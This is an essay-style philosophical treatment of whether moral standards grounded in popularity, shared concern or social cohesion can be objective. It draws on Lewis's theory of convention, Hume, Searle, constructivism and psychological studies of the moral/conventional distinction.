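# The argument that moral standards grounded in popularity or social cohesion cannot be objective

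## The argument and the terms it uses

A moral standard is a rule or norm, such as "do not torture". Some moral theories hold that a standard is correct because most people accept it, because everyone cares about what it protects, or because it holds a society together. A common objection is that such standards are merely conventional, like table manners, and therefore not objective. Critics often add that these theories commit the fallacy of appealing to popularity, or *argumentum ad populum*, which is inferring that a claim is true because most people believe it. The dispute belongs to metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true.

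### Three grounds in one town

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 900 approve of keeping the other 100 in servitude. The town has been stable for generations, and nobody is planning a revolt. What would make it true or false that the 900 may do this? Philosophers call whatever makes a claim or standard correct its ground.

One possible ground for moral standards is popularity, meaning that most or all members of a group accept a standard or approve of an act. Nine hundred people approve of the servitude and at most 100 object, so it is permissible on this ground.

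But all 1,000 townspeople care about their own freedom. Freedom is therefore a shared concern in the town, something that everyone in fact cares about, whether or not they agree on any rule. The servitude takes from 100 people a thing that every one of their masters would fight to keep, and a theorist who grounds standards in shared concern has reason to condemn it. (The reasoning has a gap. Each person cares about *their own* freedom, and it takes a further premise to get from there to a rule that protects everybody's.)

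Social cohesion is the degree to which the members of a society stay together and cooperate. A standard based on it also favours the servitude. If freeing the 100 would split the town, a cohesion theorist may even have to say that the servitude is required.

Popularity and cohesion agree here only because of the details of the example, so an objection that refutes one of these theories need not refute another. Suppose the 100 start burning barns and all work stops. The 900 still approve, so the popularity theorist's verdict doesn't change, but the cohesion theorist now has to condemn the arrangement. Or suppose 900 people come to disapprove of a servitude on which the harvest depends, so that ending it would scatter the town. The popularity theorist then has to condemn the servitude, while the cohesion theorist can permit it.

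Some philosophers ground moral standards in both popularity and social cohesion. In medical ethics, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress base four principles (autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice) on what they call the common morality. Christen, Ineichen and Tanner (2014), in *How "moral" are the principles of biomedical ethics?*, quote their description of it as norms "so widely shared that they form a stable social compact". This description combines popularity with something at least close to social cohesion.

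### The argument in five steps

Stated in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. The theory grounds moral standards in popularity, in shared concern or in social cohesion.
2. Facts of these kinds depend on human attitudes or circumstances, and they could have been different.
3. A standard whose ground could have been different in this way is merely conventional.
4. No merely conventional standard is objective.
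5. So the theory's standards are not objective.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts steps 1 to 4 has to accept step 5. The premises could still be false, and some are more secure than others.

Step 2 seems true, although some of the three grounds change more easily than others. A good speech might change the town's opinion in an evening, but it is much harder to imagine 1,000 people who do not mind losing their freedom. Cohesion depends on many things besides attitudes, including harvests and hostile neighbours.

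The argument depends mostly on step 3. A convention is a regularity that people follow because others do, where another regularity would have served about as well. *Meta-Ethics*, an open textbook from Open Education Alberta, gives two examples of truths that people make by convention. Drunk driving is illegal because a legislature acted, and spitting in public is rude because of an unspoken social understanding. The textbook defines ethical conventionalism as the view that moral truths are like these. But many rules are not conventions as defined above, even though they depend on circumstances that could have been different. If a town sits on a fault line, its builders ought to brace their walls. The rule would have no point if the fault ran elsewhere, but given where it runs, leaving the walls unbraced would not serve nearly as well. A defender of step 3 has to show that socially grounded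 moral standards are more like the rule about spitting than the rule about walls.

The word "objective" in step 4 also has more than one sense. The strongest common one is stance-independent, meaning true whatever anyone thinks, feels or would agree to. J. L. Mackie used a similar sense in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), where he distinguished objective values from things that everybody happens to value. He pointed out that people could agree in their valuing even if valuing is just something people do, with nothing further to back it up. Such agreement would produce intersubjective values, "but intersubjectivity is not objectivity". On Mackie's view, the town's unanimous concern for freedom consists of 1,000 people each valuing something, and their number does not make it a different kind of fact. Mackie also thought that the difficulty of seeing how values could be objective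 was a fairly strong reason to think that they are not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* presents an argument similar to steps 2 to 4. Conventions vary from place to place and come and go over time, which fits badly with the common idea that the basic principles of morality are universal. They also seem liable to be arbitrary. A convention appears to give a person reason to comply only when it is just, reasonable or good in some other way, and then the reason comes from a standard outside the convention. This version is more cautious than the five steps because it targets the authority of conventions and leaves room for conventions that meet a further standard. The entry treats the worry as serious but not decisive.

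Even if every premise holds, step 5 shows only that moral standards are not objective if the theory is correct. To conclude that the theory is false, a critic needs the further premise that moral standards are objective. Some defenders of these theories would deny that premise, so they can accept all five steps and keep their theory.

### Ground, evidence and the charge of appealing to popularity

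The accusation of fallacy is a different objection from the five-step argument, though the two sound alike, because it concerns an inference and the five-step argument concerns what moral standards are grounded in.

Two townspeople, Anna and Ben, both defend the servitude by pointing to the 900. Anna thinks there is a fact about whether servitude is permissible that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and that 900 people are unlikely to be mistaken about it. She treats popularity as evidence, which indicates that a claim is correct but doesn't make it correct, just as a high thermometer reading indicates a fever but doesn't cause it. Ben treats popularity as the ground of permissibility, because he thinks that for an act to be permissible in the town just *is* for most of the town to approve of it.

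The charge of fallacy fits Anna, at least if she has no reason to think the majority reliable, but it does not fit Ben. If his theory is true, his inference from "most approve" to "it is permissible" is as good as the inference from "the legislature passed it" to "it is the law". A critic who accuses Ben of a fallacy has therefore assumed that his theory is false, which is the point in dispute. The critic needs an argument about grounds, such as the five steps, to refute Ben. Those steps don't refute Anna, who never denied that the moral facts are objective.

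Some philosophers describe grounding as a one-way relation of determination, so if approval grounds permissibility, permissibility does not ground approval. Philosophers disagree about how close the relation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) reports the claim that grounding is "almost maximally intimate", with identity as the maximum, and objects that nobody has made clear what "almost" means. The one-way direction is enough to tell Anna from Ben.

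In real theories, it can be hard to tell whether shared belief serves as evidence for a moral standard or as its ground. Samprón, Balak and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical universality in medicine*, object that Beauchamp and Childress's appeal to common morality risks treating the prevalence of a belief as relevant to knowledge without explaining why common beliefs should track what is ethically correct. Like the objection that fits Anna, this one concerns evidence. But Christen and colleagues describe the common morality as the "ultimate source" of norms for Beauchamp and Childress, which sounds more like a ground, and the objection would then need rewording. Christen and colleagues' survey bears on a separate question, whether the four principles really belong to a shared morality. Students and professionals, 317 in medicine and 247 in business and finance, rated how moral they found 14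 values in their field, and values tied to the four principles scored lower than other values on several of the measures. Such a survey can cast doubt on whether people share a norm in the way a theory requires, but it can't settle whether sharing the norm would make it correct.

### The opinion of the many

The worry about popularity is at least as old as Plato. In his *Crito*, Socrates is in prison awaiting execution, and his friend Crito urges him to escape. Crito is anxious about his own reputation, since people will think that he valued his money above a friend's life. Socrates answers, "why, my dear Crito, should we care about the opinion of the many?" He says that an athlete in training listens to his physician or trainer, and will ruin his body if he follows everyone else's advice instead. Similarly, we should respect the opinion of the person who understands the just and the unjust.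 Socrates accepts the objection that the many can kill us, but says it does not change his argument.

In the comparison with the trainer, the trainer's opinion is evidence that a diet is healthy, because he knows what makes diets healthy, but his opinion does not make the diet healthy. Socrates therefore assumes that justice, like health, is something opinions can be right or wrong about. Ben would reject this assumption, because he thinks the town's approval makes an act permissible. Socrates is consistent about it, since a little later he maintains that returning evil for evil is never right, even though he says few people have ever held this view or ever will.

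Later in the dialogue, Socrates imagines the laws of Athens confronting him as he runs away. They ask whether a state can survive if individuals set aside its decisions, and they argue that he agreed to obey by staying for seventy years in a city he was free to leave. Socrates now gives great weight to the community's survival and to his agreement with it, which is consistent with his earlier dismissal of the opinion of the many. The laws' speech supports a duty to abide by the sentence even if, as Socrates suggests, it was unjust. The agreement and the city's survival bear on what he owes Athens, but the majority's vote still does not make its verdict right.

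### The main positions in metaethics

Two people can agree that the servitude is wrong but disagree about what makes it wrong, and that disagreement is metaethical. Metaethical questions also include whether morality is more a matter of taste than of truth, whether moral standards vary with culture, and how moral facts, if there are any, relate to facts about psychology, happiness and convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the field with three speakers from Plato's *Republic*. Thrasymachus holds that justice is whatever serves the interest of the stronger. Glaucon thinks it is a sensible human invention meant to secure peace and stability for everyone. Socrates denies that anyone invented it and holds that it is an independent standard for judging human conventions. Glaucon comes nearest to grounding justice in social cohesion, but he also requires the convention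 to benefit everyone, and it is hard to see what the 100 gain.

Moral realism, on the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), is the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. Its opponents are non-cognitivists, who think that moral claims express attitudes or prescriptions and don't report facts, and error theorists, who think that moral claims purport to report facts but always fail. Ben is a realist by this definition, because he thinks that "the servitude is permissible" reports the fact that a majority approves. Many philosophers think the definition is too broad and add a requirement of stance-independence. The entry itself lists, among the things at stake in the debate, the thought that what is wrong with slavery is more than a matter of taste or common social practice. Only this stronger realism conflicts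 with step 5.

Moral relativism is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a society or group. It differs from the claim that societies disagree deeply about morality, which is about what people believe and could be true even if one of the societies were mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes appraiser relativism from agent relativism. The two differ when a visitor from a society that condemns servitude judges a town that accepts it. Under appraiser relativism, the truth of a moral judgement depends on the standards of the person making it, so the visitor speaks truly in calling the servitude wrong and the townspeople speak truly in calling it permissible. Under agent relativism, it depends on the standards of the people being judged, so the visitor is mistaken.

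Morality can be relative and still be objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of someone who believes that different castes have different duties simply because that is how the universe is. This person is a relativist about duties but considers them objective. Conversely, a theorist who grounded morality in what most of humanity approves of would apply a single standard to everyone, but that standard would not be objective because it would depend entirely on what people think.

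Moral naturalists hold that moral facts are natural facts, which experience and science can investigate. Popularity, shared concern and cohesion all qualify, since a pollster or a sociologist could study them. Much of their appeal is that nobody has to explain how people come to know about a mysterious realm of values. The entry on naturalism makes stance-independence part of the view, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism allows for naturalists on whose view moral facts are not objective, such as someone who identifies goodness with whatever a person approves of. Ben is a naturalist in this wider sense of the term. So is a theorist who holds that a society needs certain standards whether or not its members realise it, though she has a much better claim to objectivity than he does.

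G. E. Moore attacked all naturalist views in 1903 with the open question argument. A person can grant that an act conforms to the rules in force in the town and still sensibly ask whether it is good, whereas nobody who understands the word "triangle" can sensibly ask whether a triangle has three sides. Moore concluded that goodness cannot be the same property as conformity to the rules, or as any other natural property. His argument does not mention contingency, so it is independent of the five steps. It is also weaker than it once seemed, because people could sensibly ask whether water is H₂O even though it is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on realism notes.

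Constructivism is the view that moral truths depend on what agents would accept under a specified procedure or from a practical standpoint. John Rawls brought the term into moral theory in lectures in 1980. Christine Korsgaard, who developed the view further, holds that moral questions have answers *because* there are correct procedures for reaching them, whereas the realist she opposes thinks a procedure is correct because it tracks answers that already exist. A constructivist would judge the servitude by whether the townspeople, servants included, would agree to it under the right conditions of reasoning, not by the 900 votes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), constructivists hope to explain how moral truths can be objective and independent of people's actual judgements while still having authority over them. Constructivist truths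 are still not stance-independent, because they depend on what agents would agree to. Whether step 5 applies to them depends on which sense of "objective" the critic has in mind.

### Where each step comes under test

Step 1 assumes that each of the three facts could serve as a ground. *Mill's argument from what everyone desires* examines this assumption for shared concern, *Whether general approval can make an act right* for popularity, and *Social cohesion as a ground for moral standards* for cohesion. *Constructivist replies: agreement under ideal conditions* discusses step 2, because what people would agree to under ideal conditions may not change with what they happen to think. It also discusses step 4. *Popular belief as evidence for a moral claim* covers the charge of fallacy, which is not one of the steps.

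*What "conventional" and "objective" can mean* comes first because steps 3 and 4 both rest on words with several meanings, and a premise that is plainly true in one sense of "conventional" or "objective" can be false in another. *Naturalist replies: the standards a society needs* then tests step 3 by considering whether a standard that meets a real need is conventional merely because the need could have been different. *Whether people treat moral rules as independent of agreement* tests the same step against experiments on how people tell moral rules from conventional ones.

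## What "conventional" and "objective" can mean

Step 3 of the argument is that a standard is merely conventional if its ground could have been different, and step 4 is that no merely conventional standard is objective. People use both "conventional" and "objective" loosely. Nelson Goodman, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), complained that "conventional" sometimes means ordinary or traditional and sometimes means artificial or optional. In a town on a fault line, bracing house walls is conventional in the first sense because every builder does it, but it is hardly optional.

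Philosophers also contrast the conventional with different things, including, on the encyclopedia's list, the natural, the universal, the factual and the objective. A critic who uses "conventional" to mean "not objective" makes step 4 true by definition. Step 3 then means that nothing is objective if its ground could have been different, which is most of what the critic set out to prove. The critic needs a definition of "conventional" that doesn't depend on objectivity, and most philosophers start from the one in David Lewis's *Convention* (1969).

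### Which side of the road

Lewis began with coordination problems, in which people want their actions to fit together and there is more than one way to do this. Suppose Anna and Ben regularly drive towards each other on a narrow road. Neither cares which side they use, as long as they don't collide. In the table, the first number in each cell is Anna's payoff and the second is Ben's.

| | Ben keeps left | Ben keeps right |
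|---|---|---|
| Anna keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Anna keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Anna thinks Ben will keep left with probability *p*, her expected payoff is *p* from keeping left and 1 − *p* from keeping right, so she should keep left if *p* is more than one half. Each person's choice depends entirely on what they expect the other to do.

An equilibrium is an outcome in which nobody could have done better by changing only their own action. The table has two, one where both drivers keep left and one where both keep right. These are also what Lewis called coordination equilibria, in which nobody would have been better off if any *one* person, themselves or somebody else, had acted differently. He required a coordination problem to have at least two of these, since otherwise people who understand their situation have little left to coordinate.

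David Lewis first defined a convention as a regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation, where everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform on condition that the others do, because the situation is a coordination problem and general conformity is one of its coordination equilibria. His later version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, explicitly requires an alternative: another regularity, incompatible with the existing one, that everyone would want everyone to follow if nearly everyone already did. For example, Sweden drove on the left until 1967, when it switched to the right.

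People can have a convention without ever agreeing on one. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents fell into the habit of letting the original caller ring back while the other person waited. The rule could have been that the person who received the call rings back, or the older of the two. These rules would have been slightly less convenient, so the alternatives to a convention don't have to be exactly as good as the convention itself. Penalties don't make a rule less conventional either. The police may punish people for driving on the wrong side, but a driver who met all the other cars on that side would join them whether or not there were police.

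The rule about which side of the road to drive on is a good example for the critic, since driving on the right in Britain is wrong only because other people there drive on the left.

### Rules without a comparable alternative

A rule against random violence works differently. Suppose Anna and Ben are neighbours who each get 3 if both are peaceful. If only one attacks, the attacker steals something but loses the other's help and ends up with 2, while the victim gets 0. If both attack, they get 1 each.

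| | Ben refrains | Ben attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anna refrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Anna attacks | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

These numbers are generous to the critic, because they allow general violence to sustain itself. When everyone attacks, a person who alone lays down his weapons drops from 1 to 0. But general violence is not a coordination equilibrium, since Anna would rise from 1 to 2 if Ben stopped attacking her. Peace is the only coordination equilibrium in the table, so the rule against violence is not a convention in Lewis's sense. (If attacking a peaceful neighbour paid 4, peace would not even be an equilibrium. The table would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by attacking whatever the other does, and Lewis excluded those as well.)

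Every number in this table depends on human interests. Creatures who felt no pain and healed instantly might get 3 in every cell, and they would have no use for the rule. Humans need it and have no comparable alternative. Step 2 of the argument can therefore be true of a rule when step 3 is false. Lewis gave a similar example from language. Welsh speakers don't use ultrasonic whistles, but this is not a convention, because humans could not use a language that depends on such sounds. Yet human ears could presumably have evolved differently. A rule can therefore depend on human interests or circumstances without being a convention in Lewis's sense.

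The critic could still point out that some details could have been different, such as whether boxing counts as violence, how hard a parent may grip a child's arm and how close one may stand to a stranger. They could have been, and some of these rules may well be conventions. But the critic's claim was about a whole class of moral standards, including the ones that protect people from being beaten up.

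Another option is to reject Lewis's definition as too narrow, as several philosophers have. Rousseau imagined hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, or else catch small game separately and eat badly. Lewis thought that always catching rabbits would be a convention for them, although everyone would prefer the stag, so his definition allows the alternative to a convention to be much worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Seumas Miller's objection that a person hunting hares doesn't care whether the others do the same, so hare hunting fails Lewis's definition and stag hunting has no conventional alternative. Miller thinks stag hunting could still be a convention. Robert Sugden also counts it as a convention when two academics exchange houses every summer and each keeps the other's house in order for as long as the other does. This is not a coordination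 equilibrium, because either would have an easier summer by leaving a mess.

Peace between neighbours looks a lot like the arrangement between the academics, so the rule against violence may be a convention in Sugden's sense. This doesn't help the critic much. Conventions seemed unable to be objective because another rule would have worked about as well, but a rule can be a convention in Sugden's sense even if no other rule would.

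Conventionality may also come in degrees. The same encyclopedia entry describes Cailin O'Connor's proposal to measure how arbitrary a solution is by how likely it was to emerge. On this view almost everything is at least a little conventional, so a critic who calls a standard "merely" conventional has to mean something like "highly conventional". A rule against random violence would presumably score low on conventionality, since it is hard to picture a lasting society without one.

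Conventions also differ from popular rules. The servitude in the town of 1,000 is popular and stable, but it is not a convention in Lewis's sense, because each of the 100 would be better off if his master alone behaved differently. Lewis said the same about a group of people who all dress alike but wish that one of their enemies would turn up in the wrong clothes. The servitude is no better for not being a convention. *Convention for One* (2026) argues that a convention may need only one person. Kate often takes a pill in the middle of the night and can't remember in the morning whether she did, so she tips the bottle over as a signal to herself. An upright bottle could have meant the same. The article admits that it has no decisive answer to someone who insists that conventions are social by definition.

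### Artificial but not arbitrary

Hume had already separated two ideas that the critic treats as one when he explained property in *Of Morals*, the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He thought people have three kinds of goods: satisfaction of mind, the advantages of the body, and possessions. Nobody can take the first from us, and anyone who deprives us of the second gains nothing by it. But other people can take our possessions undamaged, and there are never enough for everyone. Since people naturally favour themselves and their families, they would constantly fight over possessions.

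The remedy is a rule that lets everyone keep what they have. People come to follow it gradually, without promising anything, as each finds that everyone benefits from leaving the others' goods alone if the others do the same. Hume compared them to two men in a boat who row in time without discussing it. He called the result a convention, and Lewis described his own theory of convention as along the lines of Hume's. Yet Hume held that the rules of justice, though artificial, "are not arbitrary". He thought humans were an inventive species, and he was willing to call an invention natural when it was obvious and absolutely necessary.

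For Hume, a convention can be something that people made and could hardly do without. The need for some settled rule about possessions is separate from the choice of a particular one. Lewis suggested that any division of land that people keep to is a convention, and that a better convention might also provide for deaths, for instance by giving a dead man's plot to the oldest landless boy. A rule favoring the oldest girl would have worked as well, but people would still have needed some rule.

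A commune that owns everything jointly is a partial counterexample to Hume's view. Its members need a rule about scarce goods as much as anyone does, for example to settle who gets the plough on Monday, but they don't need private possession, which is what Hume had in mind.

Present-day philosophers often use an even wider sense than Hume's. Nieswandt, in *What Is Conventionalism about Moral Rights and Duties?*, defines moral conventionalists as people who believe that social practices assign many moral rights and duties and play an important role in justifying them. The definition covers Hobbes, Rawls and rule-consequentialists, who judge acts by the rules that would have the best consequences. A theory that grounds standards in social cohesion could easily be conventionalist in this sense, but it wouldn't follow that its standards are as arbitrary as the choice of which side of the road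 to drive on, because that criticism depends on the narrow sense.

### Judgements that rest on social practices

In *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Southwood (2011) asks what makes a person's judgement moral rather than conventional. Many philosophers have looked for the difference in the form of the principles involved, suggesting for example that moral principles are universal or unconditional. Others have looked for it in their content, suggesting for example that moral principles are about respect for persons and conventional ones are about appearances or tradition. Southwood rejects both approaches and proposes that conventional judgements rest on social practices in a way that moral judgements do not.

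W. A. Edmundson's review for Jotwell (2012) explains the proposal with the example of passing port. In some places, custom forbids passing the decanter to the right. A guest who says that doing so is wrong will eventually have to cite the custom to explain why, whereas nobody needs a custom to explain why rape is wrong. But someone who condemns cruelty only because "we don't do that here" is making a conventional judgement, so the subject matter alone does not determine whether a judgement is conventional.

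Practices can still play a minor part in moral judgements. Driving on the right in Britain is wrong because it endangers people, and it endangers people because everyone else drives on the left. The practice only explains why the principle against endangering people applies in this case. The principle itself doesn't rest on any practice, so Southwood can class the judgement as moral.

This makes Ben's judgement hard to classify. He thinks the servitude is permissible because most of the town approves of it, so his judgement looks conventional, and a critic might say that he isn't making a moral judgement at all. But Ben could reply that he accepts a general principle, that people everywhere may do whatever their own town approves of, and that no practice makes this principle correct. The town's approval would then only determine what the principle permits there. Edmundson mentions a judgement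 with the same structure, that there is a general duty to obey the law. It refers to a social practice, but its justification does not rest on one.

Edmundson also doubts that conventional judgements always rest on a practice. An Oxford don might defend the rule about port only by citing a general value that the custom serves, and we would still want to call his judgement conventional. Southwood replies that such a defence leaves out that the practices are *ours* and that we are attached to them. This reply is convincing for port but less so for law, where many people follow the rules without much attachment to them.

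Southwood's proposal can't establish step 3, because it sorts judgements by the justification people have in mind, and people may be wrong about what makes a standard correct. As Edmundson points out, Southwood leaves open the possibility that all moral judgements are ultimately conventional and that we mistakenly project them onto the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* finds a related mistake in some psychological experiments on how people tell moral rules from conventional ones. The researchers sometimes write as though showing that a judgement is moral also shows that it is true.

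Southwood and Eriksson (2011) argue in *Norms and Conventions* that socially accepted rules and conventions differ in concept and function, and that philosophers make a serious mistake when they treat either as a kind of the other. If they are right, a rule that exists only because a society accepts it is not necessarily a convention.

### Senses of "objective"

Step 4 holds if "objective" means stance-independent, or true regardless of what anyone thinks, feels or would agree to. A convention consists of what people do, expect and prefer, so a standard that holds only by convention isn't stance-independent. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, calls stance-independence attitude-independence and gives as an example the fact that the Earth revolves around the sun.

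Many people who call a claim objective mean only that somebody can be wrong about it. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), John Searle distinguished two senses of "objective". A mountain is objective in its mode of existence, because it would exist even if nobody had ever had a thought. Pains and money are not objective in this sense. Claims can be objective in another sense, if their truth does not depend on the preferences or point of view of the person making them. It is objectively true in this second sense that Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam, but not that he was a better painter than Rubens. It can also be objectively true that a banknote is worth ten pounds, even though money would not exist if people did not have certain attitudes.

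The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about property. Few philosophers would deny that claims about who owns what are true or false, even if conventions create the facts. Such facts need not be relative either. If my society's conventions make me the owner of my house, a visitor from a society with other conventions would be wrong to deny that I own it.

Ben's theory makes moral claims objective in this weaker sense. If a majority of the town turned against the servitude overnight, a master who still called it permissible the next morning would be mistaken, like a tourist who thinks a withdrawn banknote is still valid.

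The popularity theory does worse at explaining how a whole society can be mistaken. A good forgery might fool everyone in the country, but they can't all be wrong that this *kind* of note is money, because their acceptance makes it money. On this theory, the majority in Ben's town likewise can't be wrong about what is permissible there. A cohesion theory avoids this problem, since all 1,000 people could believe that the servitude holds the town together while it is driving the town towards civil war. A theory based on shared concern avoids it too, since people who know what they care about can still misjudge which rules protect it.

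Hopster proposes a sense of "objective" that lies between stance-independence and mere agreement. He builds on Sharon Street's constructivism, on which what a person has reason to do depends on her own values. Hopster calls the full set of a person's judgements about reasons her standpoint. A judgement is correct for her if it survives scrutiny from that standpoint in the light of the facts. In his example, Laura orders bluefin tuna without knowing that it is an endangered species. She cares about endangered species, so she is mistaken by her own values. A judgement is more objective the more varied the standpoints from which it holds, and fully objective if it holds from all of them. Hopster calls this standpoint-invariance. It does not depend on how many people approve, so all 900 might approve of the servitude and still be wrong, if they would condemn it by their own values once they had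 thought it through.

An obvious difficulty for the constructivist view that Hopster defends is a person whose values support cruelty. Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly consistent Caligula who enjoys torturing people and who, knowing all the facts, still judges that he has reason to do it. On Hopster's view this Caligula is correct, whereas if torture is wrong in the stance-independent sense, it is wrong for him too. Hopster replies that the historical Caligula was probably mistaken by his own standards, and that a perfectly consistent one would be so alien that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about him. He also suggests that such a creature might not count as a moral agent. This suggestion is unconvincing, because any judgement can hold from every standpoint if we exclude the standpoints from which it doesn't.

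Finally, people call a standard objective when it binds them regardless of what they want. Hopster calls this an inescapable authority, which gives people reasons even if none of their desires or interests are at stake. Etiquette may have something like it too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers want to say that you really ought to send a thank-you note after a dinner party, whatever you want, but nobody is sure where this "ought" comes from.

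The table shows how the five senses apply to five claims. Hopster defines standpoint-invariance for judgements about reasons, so for the factual claims, the standpoint-invariance column shows whether people would have to accept the claim whatever they value.

| Claim | Stance-independent? | Can one person be wrong? | Can a whole society be wrong? | Same from every standpoint? | Binding whatever one wants? |
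|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This note is worth ten pounds | No | Yes | About a forgery, yes; about what kind of thing is money, no | Yes | No, it requires nothing |
| Spitting in public is rude here | No | Yes | No | Yes, as a report of local custom | Disputed |
| Anna has a toothache | No, since a toothache is a feeling | Yes, except perhaps Anna | Yes, except perhaps Anna | Yes | Not by itself |
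| Drivers in Britain must keep left | No | Yes | About the text of the law, yes; about the practice, no | Yes, as a report of the law | In law, yes |
| Torturing people for fun is wrong | Disputed | Yes, on all three grounds | Not if popularity is the ground; otherwise yes | Disputed | Disputed |

The toothache example shows that the definition of stance-independence is too strict. Anna's toothache depends on what she feels, but even a unanimous opinion that she has no toothache would not make it go away. The wrongness of torture presumably depends partly on how it feels to the victim, but few people would conclude from this that its wrongness is a matter of opinion. A more careful definition would require a claim to be true whatever anyone thinks or feels *about the claim itself, or about the standard behind it*.

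Under the careful definition, popularity still fails because it consists of people approving of an act or accepting a standard. Cohesion can pass because a rule's effect on the town is distinct from the townspeople's opinion of the rule. Shared concern can also pass, since the servitude frustrates the 100 people's concern for their freedom whatever anyone thinks of rules about servitude. Mackie would still not have called a standard based on either one objective, but his objection is not that it is conventional.

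### A definition in a recent debate

In June 2025, members of an online forum for effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, debated whether morality is objective. The opening contribution defined objective moral truths as stance-independent, meaning that they do not depend on what anyone thinks. On this definition, it is objectively true that a person has arms, but not that ice cream is tasty. A moral claim could then fail to be objectively true by being neither true nor false, by being false, or by being true only because of what somebody thinks. The contribution argued that the claim that slavery and torture are wrong does not seem to fit any of these descriptions.

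The last description applies to one man's whim, to the votes of 900 masters and to an agreement that everyone affected would reach under ideal conditions. It seems absurd that one man's opinion could make torture wrong or permissible, but much less obviously absurd that such an agreement could. A constructivist who accepts the definition concedes that morality is not objective before anyone has examined the details of constructivism. Cohesion is harder to classify under the definition, because whether a rule holds a society together is not a matter of what anyone thinks.

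The same contribution also called it an objective fact that someone won a school debating round, although the result depended on the judges' opinions. This fits Searle's weaker sense of "objective" much better than stance-independence. Ben could use the example, since on his theory an act becomes permissible in much the same way that a debater wins a round.

Another participant rejected moral truths that hold apart from any standard, but thought there are objective facts about which actions best satisfy a given set of values. His opponent answered that the most important disagreement is about which standards are really warranted. They could have agreed that if the masters' concern for freedom extends to other people, the servitude objectively violates it. They would still have disagreed about whether a master who cares only about his own freedom is making a mistake.

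## Whether people treat moral rules as independent of agreement

The five steps count against a theory only if moral standards are objective, and many philosophers support this premise by appealing to how morality seems to ordinary people. They argue that the wrongness of torture strikes people as something they discover, so we should assume that they do discover it until somebody shows otherwise. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, call this the presumptive argument and note that even most opponents of moral realism have accepted that their own view starts at a disadvantage. The argument depends on a claim about what people think, and psychologists have gathered relevant evidence since the 1970s.

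### Rules that a teacher can cancel

Elliot Turiel, Larry Nucci and other psychologists interviewed children about breaking rules. In some examples, a child pulled another's hair or pushed someone off a swing. In others, a child talked in class without being called on. The interviewers asked whether the act was wrong, why, and how serious it was. They also asked whether it would be all right if the teacher said the school had no rule against it, and whether it would be wrong in other places.

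According to *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007), children usually say that hurting someone is wrong whatever the teacher says, and wrong elsewhere too, citing harm, justice or rights. They usually say that talking in class is less serious and that a teacher could allow it. Researchers have found the same pattern in children as young as three and a half, in adults of many nationalities and religions, and in children with autism, but not in psychopaths.

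So people think differently about the rule against hurting others and the rule about talking in class. But a teacher who cancels a rule doesn't change what everyone else thinks. Goodwin and Darley (2009), in *The Perceived Objectivity of Ethical Beliefs*, point out that someone who calls an act wrong even without a rule must think its wrongness has a deeper source, but that source could still be the community's attitudes. Ben, who thinks the town's approval makes acts permissible, could agree with the children that hair-pulling stays wrong when a teacher permits it. His reason would be that the town still disapproves. He would disagree with the children only about a town where nobody minds hair-pulling.

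Children also give these answers about some rules that have little to do with harm. Mordecai Nisan found that children in traditional Arab villages in Israel gave most of the "moral" answers even about calling a teacher by his first name. Shaun Nichols found that American children did the same for disgusting breaches of etiquette. American college students also thought these breaches were wrong whatever an authority said, but not that they were wrong everywhere. How to address a teacher looks like just a convention, so people can treat a rule as independent of agreement when it probably isn't.

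### Harm with permission

Kelly and colleagues noticed that every harmful act in the earlier studies was the kind that happens in a schoolyard, even in studies of imprisoned murderers. They presented a wider range of cases to 1,635 adults online. Each participant read two versions of one story, judged whether the act in each was OK, and rated how bad it was from 0 to 9. In one story, a teacher spanks a disruptive boy who keeps hitting other children. The law and her principal forbid spanking in one version and allow it in the other.

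| Act | Said it was OK when not prohibited | Said it was OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing military trainees | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Everyone judged both versions, so at least 39% of the participants who read about the spanking changed their answer. Kelly and colleagues conclude that many people do not treat rules against harm as independent of authority.

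This conclusion may be hasty. In the version where spanking is illegal, the teacher also breaks the law and disobeys her principal. Someone who sees nothing wrong with spanking itself can condemn her for that alone. His judgement then rests on a general duty to obey the law, as in Edmundson's example, and he never accepted a rule against spanking that an authority could cancel. The results for prisoner abuse and hair-pulling are also fairly close to Turiel's, since about 85% of participants rejected these acts even when nobody had prohibited them.

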